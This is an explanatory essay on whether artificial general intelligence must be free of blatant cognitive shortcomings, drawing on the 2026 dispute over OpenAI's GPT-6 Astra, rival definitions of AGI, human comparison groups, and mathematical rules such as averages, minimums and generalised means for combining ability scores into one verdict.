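# Must artificial general intelligence be free of cognitive shortcomings?

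## What the question means and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad rather than narrow competence. A program that only plays chess is narrow, however well it plays. An AGI would handle mathematics, office work, conversation and unfamiliar problems. Researchers disagree about how broad and how strong that competence must be, including whether a system can count as AGI if it plainly and repeatedly fails at something most people find easy. Some definitions exclude such a system, some include it if it can work around the weakness, and some require only competence across most areas.

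In September 2026 this became a public quarrel over a single model. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind the ChatGPT chatbot, released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Information Age reported. He was less exact about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next. On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reproduces the full post, which includes two chip counts but doesn't define AGI. Hours later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, objected that Huang had offered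 "no evidence and no definitions", a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Huang had an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), which fairly adds that an interest does not make a claim false. Marcus also had a stake, because at the end of 2024 he had made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about AI's ability to master ten hard tasks.

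Each camp could cite facts about Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. It also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. However, the consultancy Forrester pointed out that Astra lost whatever it learned while playing the games when the run ended, and Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet completed any of the ten tasks in the bet. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that it was not claiming AGI. Forrester announced that AGI had arrived, though barely competent, despite the memory limitation it had identified.

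The dispute was partly about evidence. Marcus called the robustness of Astra's new abilities the key question, and on launch day nobody outside OpenAI could say much about it. But more tests would not have settled the dispute, because the parties were testing for different things.

### Where the term comes from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and serve in any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Few people noticed the phrase. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase and suggested it to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was looking for a title for a book of essays.

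Goertzel's circle wanted a name for a goal that most of the field had dropped. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, some researchers felt their colleagues were training computers for single tasks and losing sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, disliked the new label because she saw it as a slight on everybody else's research, some of which, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance the field.

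So "general" began as the opposite of "narrow". Did it also mean "free of glaring flaws"? Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus come close to saying so. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the early definitions put robustness and transfer to new situations at the centre, and that later writers weakened the term by equating it with benchmark scores or with economically useful work. Their chief exhibit is the definition that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. The formula behind that definition supports them only in part. It is

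$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. This is a weighted sum. An agent can do badly in one environment and make up the loss elsewhere, so a single failure disqualifies nobody. The weights do favour simple environments, however, so failing at something simple costs more than failing at something intricate. The formula also has no cut-off above which an agent counts as generally intelligent.

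The meaning of AGI has since changed in two ways. First, it narrowed. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. But robots kept struggling with physical tasks such as doing laundry and opening doors, and the field dropped such tasks from the definition. By Mitchell's account, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Second, the required level of ability rose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains to Musser that many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task that could be put into words.

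### When the definition had a price

Companies adopted the term in the 2010s. OpenAI, founded in 2015, made AGI its mission, and its agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, made the definition a contractual matter. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, which traces the clause through its versions, OpenAI's board could originally declare that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then lose its licence while OpenAI kept the technology. A declaration could therefore have been worth a great deal to OpenAI, at equal cost to Microsoft, and neither company had a neutral test to appeal to.

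The companies tried to define the trigger. One version reportedly tied it to roughly $100 billion in profit, which would not require a system to be free of cognitive shortcomings, only to earn enough money. In October 2025 the companies moved to verification by an independent expert panel, with 2030 as the backstop. As late as 27 February 2026 they jointly said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

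Two months later the clause was gone. Under the terms that OpenAI published on 27 April, its revenue-share payments to Microsoft run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a programmer who had followed the clause, inferred from that phrase that it no longer applied. Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing support his inference. According to a report relayed by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's president could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era in September 2026 without starting any legal process.

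### Four families of definition

Economic definitions measure AGI by the work it can do. The best-known, in OpenAI's charter, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that labour markets, wages and regulation determine what counts as valuable, so the threshold rests on a value judgement. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman used a cruder economic test when he asked Huang whether AI could build a technology business worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved. Huang's September post did not mention that test.

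Cognitive definitions compare an AI with a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured by scores on ten abilities. Marcus, who complained that Huang had no definition, helped to develop this one.

A third family is based on learning. François Chollet, who designed the first of the ARC tests, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. On this view, having many skills is little evidence of intelligence if the system needed vast amounts of data to acquire them. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, criticizes today's models for much the same reason. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should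 not have to devour the entire internet.

The fourth approach replaces the yes-or-no question with a grid. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) from performance (how well it does them). A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. The performance levels are "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. The paper placed ChatGPT and similar models of the time at "Emerging AGI". Scientific American noted that it does not specify which tasks to test or how many of them make a system general. A sceptic about a particular model could use that omission to support almost any objection.

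### Jaggedness

The choice among these families matters more because AI systems don't improve at everything at the same rate. Researchers use the word "jaggedness" for very uneven ability, with superhuman results on some tasks and failures on others that people find easy. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) gives an example from the economist Basil Halperin, who called current models "astounding". On the weekend after Astra's release, he asked an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours.

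This is one man's chore, and the model did complete it. But very few people with an astounding command of science and programming would need three hours of supervision to copy some playlists, and definitions modelled on people do not account for this combination. People who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others, so a few tests are a good guide to a person's other abilities, but a much weaker guide to a machine's. The observation that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse, dates to 1988 and is known as Moravec's paradox.

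### Four choices and three standards

Anyone who defines AGI has to make four choices, knowingly or not. Johnson encountered several of them when she tried to interpret another of OpenAI's phrasings, "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, smarter at what, and with the help of which tools.

The question "Which humans?" is about the choice of comparison group. An unskilled adult, the median professional and the leading expert in every field are very different standards, and writers slide from one to another. Roytburg illustrates the well-educated adult with the tasks from the bet between Marcus and Brundage, but one of these is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Forrester similarly complains that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

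A definition of artificial general intelligence also needs an aggregation rule, which turns results on many abilities into one verdict. A system that scores 95 out of 100 on nine abilities and 5 on a tenth has an average of 86. It may qualify under a definition based on the average but not under one based on the lowest score. Marcus and Brundage chose a rule between these two, under which success on at least eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

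How one treats workarounds matters most for memory. Current models do not learn permanently from experience after training, but they can write notes and read them back. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits inside the model or on a scratchpad is a detail, and that what counts is whether the whole system learns and adapts as one would expect. Forrester gave Astra only a bare pass on learning, partly because the model had needed a special harness (software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and gives it tools). The question is whether to judge the model alone or together with its notes and tools.

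The last issue is how to search for flaws. An examiner can run a fixed list of tests or look for anything that breaks the system. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was referring to the second approach when he said he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Fixed tests can reveal only the failures their designers thought to include. An open search has no natural end, and it becomes more likely to find a flaw the longer it continues.

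Different settings of these choices produce the three standards that the rest of the discussion compares.

Under a **strict standard**, one blatant shortcoming is enough to show that a system is not AGI. Walsh's wager makes sense only under a standard like this, because otherwise a single trivial failure would not rule out AGI.

Under a **workaround standard**, a system may have shortcomings as long as it can work around every blatant one. A model that forgets everything between sessions could pass if its notes worked as well as memory would. Brockman's view of the scratchpad fits this standard.

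Under a **tolerant standard**, AGI must be competent in most areas but can have some lasting gaps. OpenAI's charter fits this standard because of the word "most" in its definition of AGI.

If the tasks and the comparison group stay the same, a system that meets the strict standard also meets the workaround standard, because it has no blatant shortcomings to work around. A system that meets the workaround standard will normally meet the tolerant one too, so AGI arrives earliest by the tolerant standard and latest by the strict one. This order can change if the comparison group changes. Marcus and Brundage's test is tolerant, since a system may fail two tasks out of ten, but it could well be harder to pass than a strict test that compares the system with Walsh's eight-year-old.

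## Which failures count as shortcomings

Nearly every human would lose to a chess grandmaster, so when a language model loses to one, that failure is a shortcoming only if the model ought to match grandmasters. Definitions of AGI differ on whom a system ought to match. The recurring candidates are a typical person, a well-educated adult, a trained expert, the best human in each field, and humanity as a whole.

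### Five yardsticks and a game of chess

Definitions of AGI compare it with different groups of people. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg described "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" as one that covers the entire range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its performance at economically valuable work, which implies a comparison with the people who do that work now, who are usually trained for it. The ARC Prize Foundation sets one of the highest standards in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Humanity as a whole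 is a still higher standard, because people working together over generations have achieved things that no individual could.

Chess shows how much the choice matters. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap $d$ between two ratings predicts the share of the points that the weaker player will win:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{\,d/400}}$$

*LLM CHESS* (December 2025), a benchmark that pits language models against a chess program, rated the strongest model it tested, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, at about 758, slightly above the average player. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two papers rate models differently, so the jump from 758 to 2201 is only a rough guide to progress. The median grandmaster's rating for fast games on the website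 Lichess is 2730. By the formula, Gemini's expected score in a hundred games against that grandmaster is about five points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is about two.

GPT-5.6 Sol would easily beat a typical person at chess, since a typical person rarely or never plays. It would also beat most well-educated adults, because a degree doesn't teach chess. Against a trained expert, the result depends on who counts as one. Many serious amateurs would get a close game, while a grandmaster would win nearly every time. But there are only 1,899 grandmasters, fewer than one for every 10,000 active online players. The model falls short of the best human, and further short of humanity as a whole, because people have also built chess engines that no human can beat.

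The wording of a result can hide the standard used to measure it. The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3 and that each passed an "easy for humans" bar. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept the game if at least two of them finished it. Six or more people finished many of the games, but on some of them a typical person may well have failed. "Humans can solve 100%" is therefore true of the test group as a whole, but perhaps no one in the group could solve every game. The baseline for efficiency is also selective, because it is the median performer among only those who completed a level. If the September comparison of Astra with the median player used that baseline, Astra's result was more impressive than it sounds.

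### The argument from human gaps

The best-known case for a modest yardstick appeared in Nature in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with a yes. The four of them, from the University of California San Diego, work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Their argument, as it emerges from the long quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and from Erika Johnson's article for their university, goes like this:

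1. Humans have general intelligence. Some people deny even this, but Chen and colleagues set that view aside.
2. General intelligence comes in degrees. It consists of abilities that are broad enough (mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning, creative work) and deep enough, and any exact threshold is arbitrary. Clear cases anchor the meaning: a person has it and a pocket calculator does not.
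3. Every person lacks a great many abilities. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality, and nobody can do every cognitive task. The whole species lacks some abilities, such as an octopus's independent control of eight arms.
4. So general intelligence cannot require perfection or universality. It cannot require a humanlike mind either, because the human brain is only one possible design, and it does not require superintelligence.
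5. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and we should judge machines in the same way.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second tier is expert performance, which includes gold-medal results at mathematical olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, which is as much as we ask of people.

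The fourth step rules out perfection as a requirement for general intelligence. It is a weaker argument against the strict standard, because it shows only that some gaps are compatible with general intelligence, and a strict definition can allow some gaps. People's gaps lie mostly in specialised skills and differ from one person to the next, but almost every healthy adult can remember this morning's conversation or learn a card game from a friend. A definition that required all of these common abilities and nothing more would not require a machine to be superhuman. Chen and colleagues need a further argument to show that a machine could lack one of these abilities and still have general intelligence.

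Some of that argument is in their answers to objections. They answer ten, by the count in Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), and at least five of these allege that the models lack something people have. They answer the complaint that models hallucinate (state falsehoods with confidence) by saying that this is becoming rarer and that people also have false memories, biases and illusions. They answer the complaint that models need far more examples than a child does by comparing two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. They compare a model that acts only when prompted to the Oracle of Delphi, which needed no goals of its own to give intelligent answers, and a model without a body to an alien talking by radio, or to Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.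 They also say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

Mindplex describes a system that fails at an easy task, counting the letters in a word, while solving a hard problem in bioengineering. According to Mindplex's summary, Chen and colleagues consider dismissing such a system's intelligence as fake an anthropocentric bias.

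These replies vary in strength. The oracle reply is persuasive if the question is whether the oracle's answers are intelligent, but less so if AGI is supposed to do a job. The chess masters are a weak analogy because both have finished learning, whereas a general system keeps facing tasks it has not yet learned. If it needs a million examples to learn a task and has only ten, it cannot do it.

### What the critics replied

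Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They begin with a common definition on which AGI can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which makes humans the standard. But when critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call requiring them anthropocentric. Another reader, Will Conner, objected that the example of the alien on the radio shows at most that a bodiless being can be intelligent, not that it can have *general* intelligence. Both have a point. If humans are the standard, excluding something humans do requires a reason, and its being specific to humans can't be that reason. Chen and colleagues could repair the definition by limiting it to tasks done through language or a computer, but choosing a narrower standard wouldn't show that the wider one was biased.

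Other critics reject the fifth step. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argued that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. Our concept of intelligence comes from the human mind, and we don't fully know how that mind produces its behaviour, whereas we know how a language model works because engineers built it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). That mechanism explains the model's behaviour without appeal to intelligence. To establish AGI, Vannacci would want evidence that the mechanism cannot fully explain what the system does.

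This would make the verdict depend on our ignorance. A complete account of the brain would presumably explain human behaviour too, and nobody would conclude that humans had stopped being intelligent. Leon Bergen, one of the four, also disputes how much the known mechanism explains, and told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more careful version of the point at Daily Nous. A big enough look-up table could give a suitable reply to every typed message without being intelligent, so intelligence cannot be defined as good output. Good output can still be evidence of intelligence, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else we know about the system.

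Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers optimise language models to sound like people, so evaluating them by whether they sound like people is circular. This is a good objection to the lowest tier of evidence, but it is much weaker against a mathematical proof or a working program. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

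Vannacci's and Maudlin's objections would apply even to a model with no gaps. They concern whether a machine is intelligent, whereas the strict, workaround and tolerant standards differ on how uneven an intelligent machine's abilities may be. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, is closer to that dispute, describing human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". On that view, the answer to the question in *Nature* is yes in one sense and no in another.

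### Two declarations and a strict reply

Two other writers declared early in 2026 that AGI had arrived, and both listed things it could not do. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) argues that language models are general in the plain sense of the word because they do a vast number of things, while earlier landmark systems each did one. He dates the threshold to 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 did well on a wide range of language tasks without special training for each. He grants that these models cannot act in the physical world and still fail at many purely symbolic tasks, but in his view a system can be general without being able to do everything. He calls their generality "immediate", as distinct from the "eventual" generality of a diligent human who keeps working at a problem until it is solved. Sloan also admits to a tactical motive, which is to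 stop the industry from promising that utopia is always one more investment away.

Gordon Worley, a programmer with 25 years in the AGI debate, made a more demanding case in *AGI is Here* (2026). He wrote that in 2018 he would have required an AGI to reason about new things, plan, achieve goals, and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He thought Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 met the first three criteria. He considered the fourth debatable because neither could make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed their harnesses for that and called the result "minimum viable AGI". His evidence was his own daily work with the models, which was nearly all programming. One reader said the models are much less competent at other work, and another said he gave no examples for the first three criteria. Worley conceded that he was not trying to make a rigorous argument.

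A commenter in the same discussion gave the purest version of the strict standard, writing that an AI is "unambiguously narrow" if anyone can name a computer task that a typical human can do and the AI cannot. In the commenter's numerical version, an AGI must do better than 50% of human participants on every task that the examiners can define. The argument for this standard is that "narrow AI" means AI that matches humans at some things and not at others, so "general" has no meaning unless it rules out exceptions.

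That argument depends on an unusual sense of "narrow". A system that handles ten thousand kinds of task and fails at one is not narrow in the way a chess program is. Sloan's plain reading preserves the contrast between narrow and general systems.

A definition that requires beating the human median on every task would classify almost every human as narrow. Half of all people beat the median on any one task, so if ten tasks drew on unrelated abilities, only one person in 1,024 would beat it on all ten. People's abilities are somewhat correlated, which raises that share, but a test may include thousands of tasks. Requiring only what "a typical human can do" excludes fewer people, but it can still exclude most of them. If 95% of adults can do each of a hundred tasks and their failures are unrelated, only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, can do all hundred. If 99.9% can do each task, about 90% can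 do them all. A definition that requires success on every task can therefore include most humans only if practically everybody can do each one.

### Must a definition include most humans?

Chen and colleagues, Mindplex and many others rely on the rule of thumb that a test of general intelligence is flawed if most people would fail it. This rules out some standards, such as matching the best human in every field. Nobody has ever done that, so the standard would exclude all humans, who were the only clear examples of general intelligence.

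The usual objection to using an average person as the standard is that AGI became worth discussing because of the prospect of advances such as new medicines and scientific theories, which come from a small minority of people. A machine that matched only the median adult would produce none of them. For this reason, a commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among readers of a philosophy blog, thought peak human ability a reasonable standard. Another reader there argued that fairness also requires a higher standard, because a machine has data, memory and energy that no human has, and a human with the same resources would do at least as well. This reader likened ignoring that difference to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight.

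The point about resources matters a great deal if intelligence is efficiency in learning, as Chollet holds, but much less to someone who only wants to know what the system can do. The point about discoveries is correct, but it shows only that the median adult is the wrong milestone for some purposes. "General" can still cover ordinary people while forecasters and governments watch for rarer abilities, roughly as Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI allows.

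Requiring AGI to be brilliant also gives no reason to require that its abilities be even. Astra did much better at research-level mathematics than at operating a computer. A system like that could satisfy people who want discoveries long before it satisfied anyone who wants no blatant gaps, while the reverse could be true of a system whose abilities were as even as an ordinary adult's.

### Human blind spots

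People have systematic failings too. Two lines of equal length look unequal if the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Most people can hold only a few items in mind at once, and they judge risks by how easily they can recall examples. Are these the same kind of failing as a model's failure to count letters?

Human visual illusions and a machine's errors in counting letters are both by-products of how the system came about. But if human performance is the standard, a failing that all people share doesn't count as a shortcoming. Everyone sees the two equal lines in the illusion as unequal, so nobody falls below the human norm by doing so. If calculators set the standard, our inability to multiply two ten-digit numbers in our heads would look as ridiculous as a miscounted letter looks to us. This part of the complaint about anthropocentric bias is sound. The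 machine's failures still matter, however, if the definition is meant to establish whether a machine can take over what people do, because human work and institutions already allow for human failings but not for the machine's new ones.

A second possible difference is that people often know where they are weak. One reader at Daily Nous bet, without offering data, that a philosophy professor could say roughly which of their answers were shaky, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, which Quattrociocchi helped to run, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating even if the uncertainty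 was stated in the input. The experiment tested only one kind of judgement, in models that have since been replaced, so it supports a difference in degree at that time and not a permanent difference in kind.

Neurological deficits are the hardest case for anyone who thinks general intelligence requires a minimum set of common abilities. David Duffy, another Daily Nous reader, compares language models to people with particular deficits, such as the severe memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome. People with that condition may be unable to form lasting new memories, which nearly every adult can do, but Duffy does not think this removes their general intelligence, and most people would agree. A defender of the strict standard can reply that such people usually need a lot of help, and that AGI is meant to name a system that could stand in for people without help. That is a reasonable use of the term,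 but it concerns usefulness and independence more than intelligence.

### What makes a failure blatant

The strict and workaround standards both depend on the word "blatant", which few writers define. A drawing of a possum is a good test case. According to a commenter in Leiter Reports, the statistician Gary Smith asked language models to draw a possum and label body parts. The possums were fine, but the labels were more or less random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. Any child who knows where a dog's ears are could do better. Another commenter replied that this was probably an engineering fault, because companies had trained the vision components separately and attached them afterwards. That commenter predicted that models would pass within one to three years.

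The reply may well be right, but it concerns how long the failure will last, and a blatant failure can be temporary. This one was blatant for three reasons. First, nearly everybody can do the task. Losing to a grandmaster is not a blatant failure, and neither is failing an ARC-AGI-3 game that only two people in ten could finish. Second, the failure was easy to find, since a single ordinary request exposed it. Legg once used ease of discovery as the whole test, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that if you can't, "with some effort", find a task where the machine falls short, you have an AGI for all practical purposes. Third, the failure recurred. A mistake that disappears on the second attempt is a slip, like the mislabeling people do when they are tired.

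A failure's importance is plainly relevant to whether we should care about it, but it is better left out of the meaning of "blatant" and argued about openly. Hardly anyone needs a labelled possum, whereas a model that cannot retain what it learned yesterday is at a disadvantage in almost any job. A commenter on *AGI is Here* predicted that a system would one day meet a strict definition except for a few things that "don't seem very important", and that people would be tempted to call it AGI anyway. If "blatant" also meant important, defenders and critics of the strict standard could agree on every test result and still argue about which failures were trivial. It is clearer to call a failure blatant when it recurs, when an ordinary user would run into it without looking for it, and when practically any adult would succeed at the same task.

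Even with that definition, the list of blatant failures changes quickly. In March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, including on games that most of the human testers had finished. Six months later, Astra did better than the median player on most levels.

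## How strengths and weaknesses are combined into one verdict

Even if we knew everything a system can and cannot do, we would need a rule for combining its strengths and weaknesses to decide whether it is AGI. Most definitions leave this rule vague. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) states its rule in numbers, so anyone can change it and see whether the verdict changes.

### Ten abilities and one score

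The scheme takes its abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and counts a system as an AGI if it scores 100%. It divides each 10% among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, consists of linking new pieces of information (4%), remembering the gist of stories and events (3%) and remembering things exactly (3%). One sample task is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

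The table gives the results for two OpenAI models, with each ability marked out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
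| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Memory storage contributed nothing.

These figures are out of date. The project website for *A Definition of AGI* shows scores for these two models but none from 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI rates newer models on a single index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162.5. But that index is not a percentage of human ability, and a rise in it doesn't show whether the memory gap has closed. Even for 2025, the 57 describes only one company's model. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude models of the time hallucinated far less. Adam Khoja is also one of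 the scheme's authors.

Because no ability can score above 100, the average reaches 100 only when every ability does. Taken literally, the definition is extremely strict, and it would be just as strict if it used the lowest score instead of the average. A system that could not tell which of two notes was higher would lose a point for musical judgement and fail, as would a deaf professor. According to the paper, 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a university degree implies.

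The blog post *a bad definition of agi* (October 2025) asks whether the claim is that *some* AGIs would score 100% or that *all* of them would. The first claim is plausible but doesn't define AGI. The post argues that the second is false, because a machine could think as well as a person but be built so differently that it would fail tests designed for single human minds. Its example is a fictional species whose members are individually no cleverer than wolves but form intelligent packs. The deaf professor is a more realistic example of the same point.

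The average starts to matter when people read 57 as "roughly halfway", as Khoja and Hiscott do, or set the threshold below 100. Their forecast concerns a score above 95, which a system could reach with nine perfect abilities and a little over half marks for the tenth. A system scoring 90 could lack the tenth ability altogether. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, so the paper recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

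### Averages, products and minimums

Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be a system's scores on $n$ abilities. Three common ways of combining them are the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), the geometric mean and the minimum:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i \qquad G=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}s_i\Big)^{1/n} \qquad L=\min(s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the $n$-th root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. All three belong to one family, the generalised mean:

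$$M_p=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p=1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At $p=-1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

GPT-5's profile shows how much the verdict depends on the way scores are combined. The last column of the next table shows the results if its memory storage score rose from 0 to 50 and its other scores stayed the same.

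| Rule | $p$ | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 57 | 62 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | about 57 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | about 53 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 30 |

The same improvement in memory raises the overall score by 5 points under one rule and 57 under another. If the overall score is simply the lowest individual score, it rises by 30 points, and further memory gains would add nothing because speed is now the lowest.

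Using the minimum score applies the strict standard, since one ability below the pass mark is enough to fail. Using an average with a pass mark below 100 applies the tolerant standard. The geometric mean falls between them, because a system can pass with some weak abilities, but a 0 for any ability makes the overall score 0. None of these rules applies the workaround standard, which affects how each ability is scored before the scores are combined. For example, a judge who thought a model's written notes could do half of what human memory does would enter 50 for memory, where *A Definition of AGI* enters 0 because it gives no credit for such substitutes.

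### A score that penalises unevenness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets brilliance in some abilities hide the complete absence of others. The proposed remedy avoids choosing a single value of $p$. It calculates $M_p$ for every value from −1 to 1, draws the results as a curve and takes the curve's average height:

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}M_p\,dp$$

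The overall score is the area under the curve divided by its width. A system that scores 60 on everything has a flat curve and gets 60. An uneven system has a curve that drops as $p$ falls, so its overall score is well below its ordinary average. For GPT-5, Fourati reports 58 at $p=1$, 50 at 0.5, 16 at 0, and 0 at both −0.5 and −1, which gives an overall score of 24, compared with 7 for GPT-4.

Two of those numbers differ from the table above. The starting point is 58 rather than 57 because working memory must have been counted as 50. The other nine scores are identical, and the breakdown of working memory in Fourati's appendix adds up to 40, as in the original scheme. The 16 at $p=0$ should strictly be zero, but the method replaces a score of zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula defined when $p$ is negative. With a true zero, the final score would be about 22, so neither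 difference changes the conclusion.

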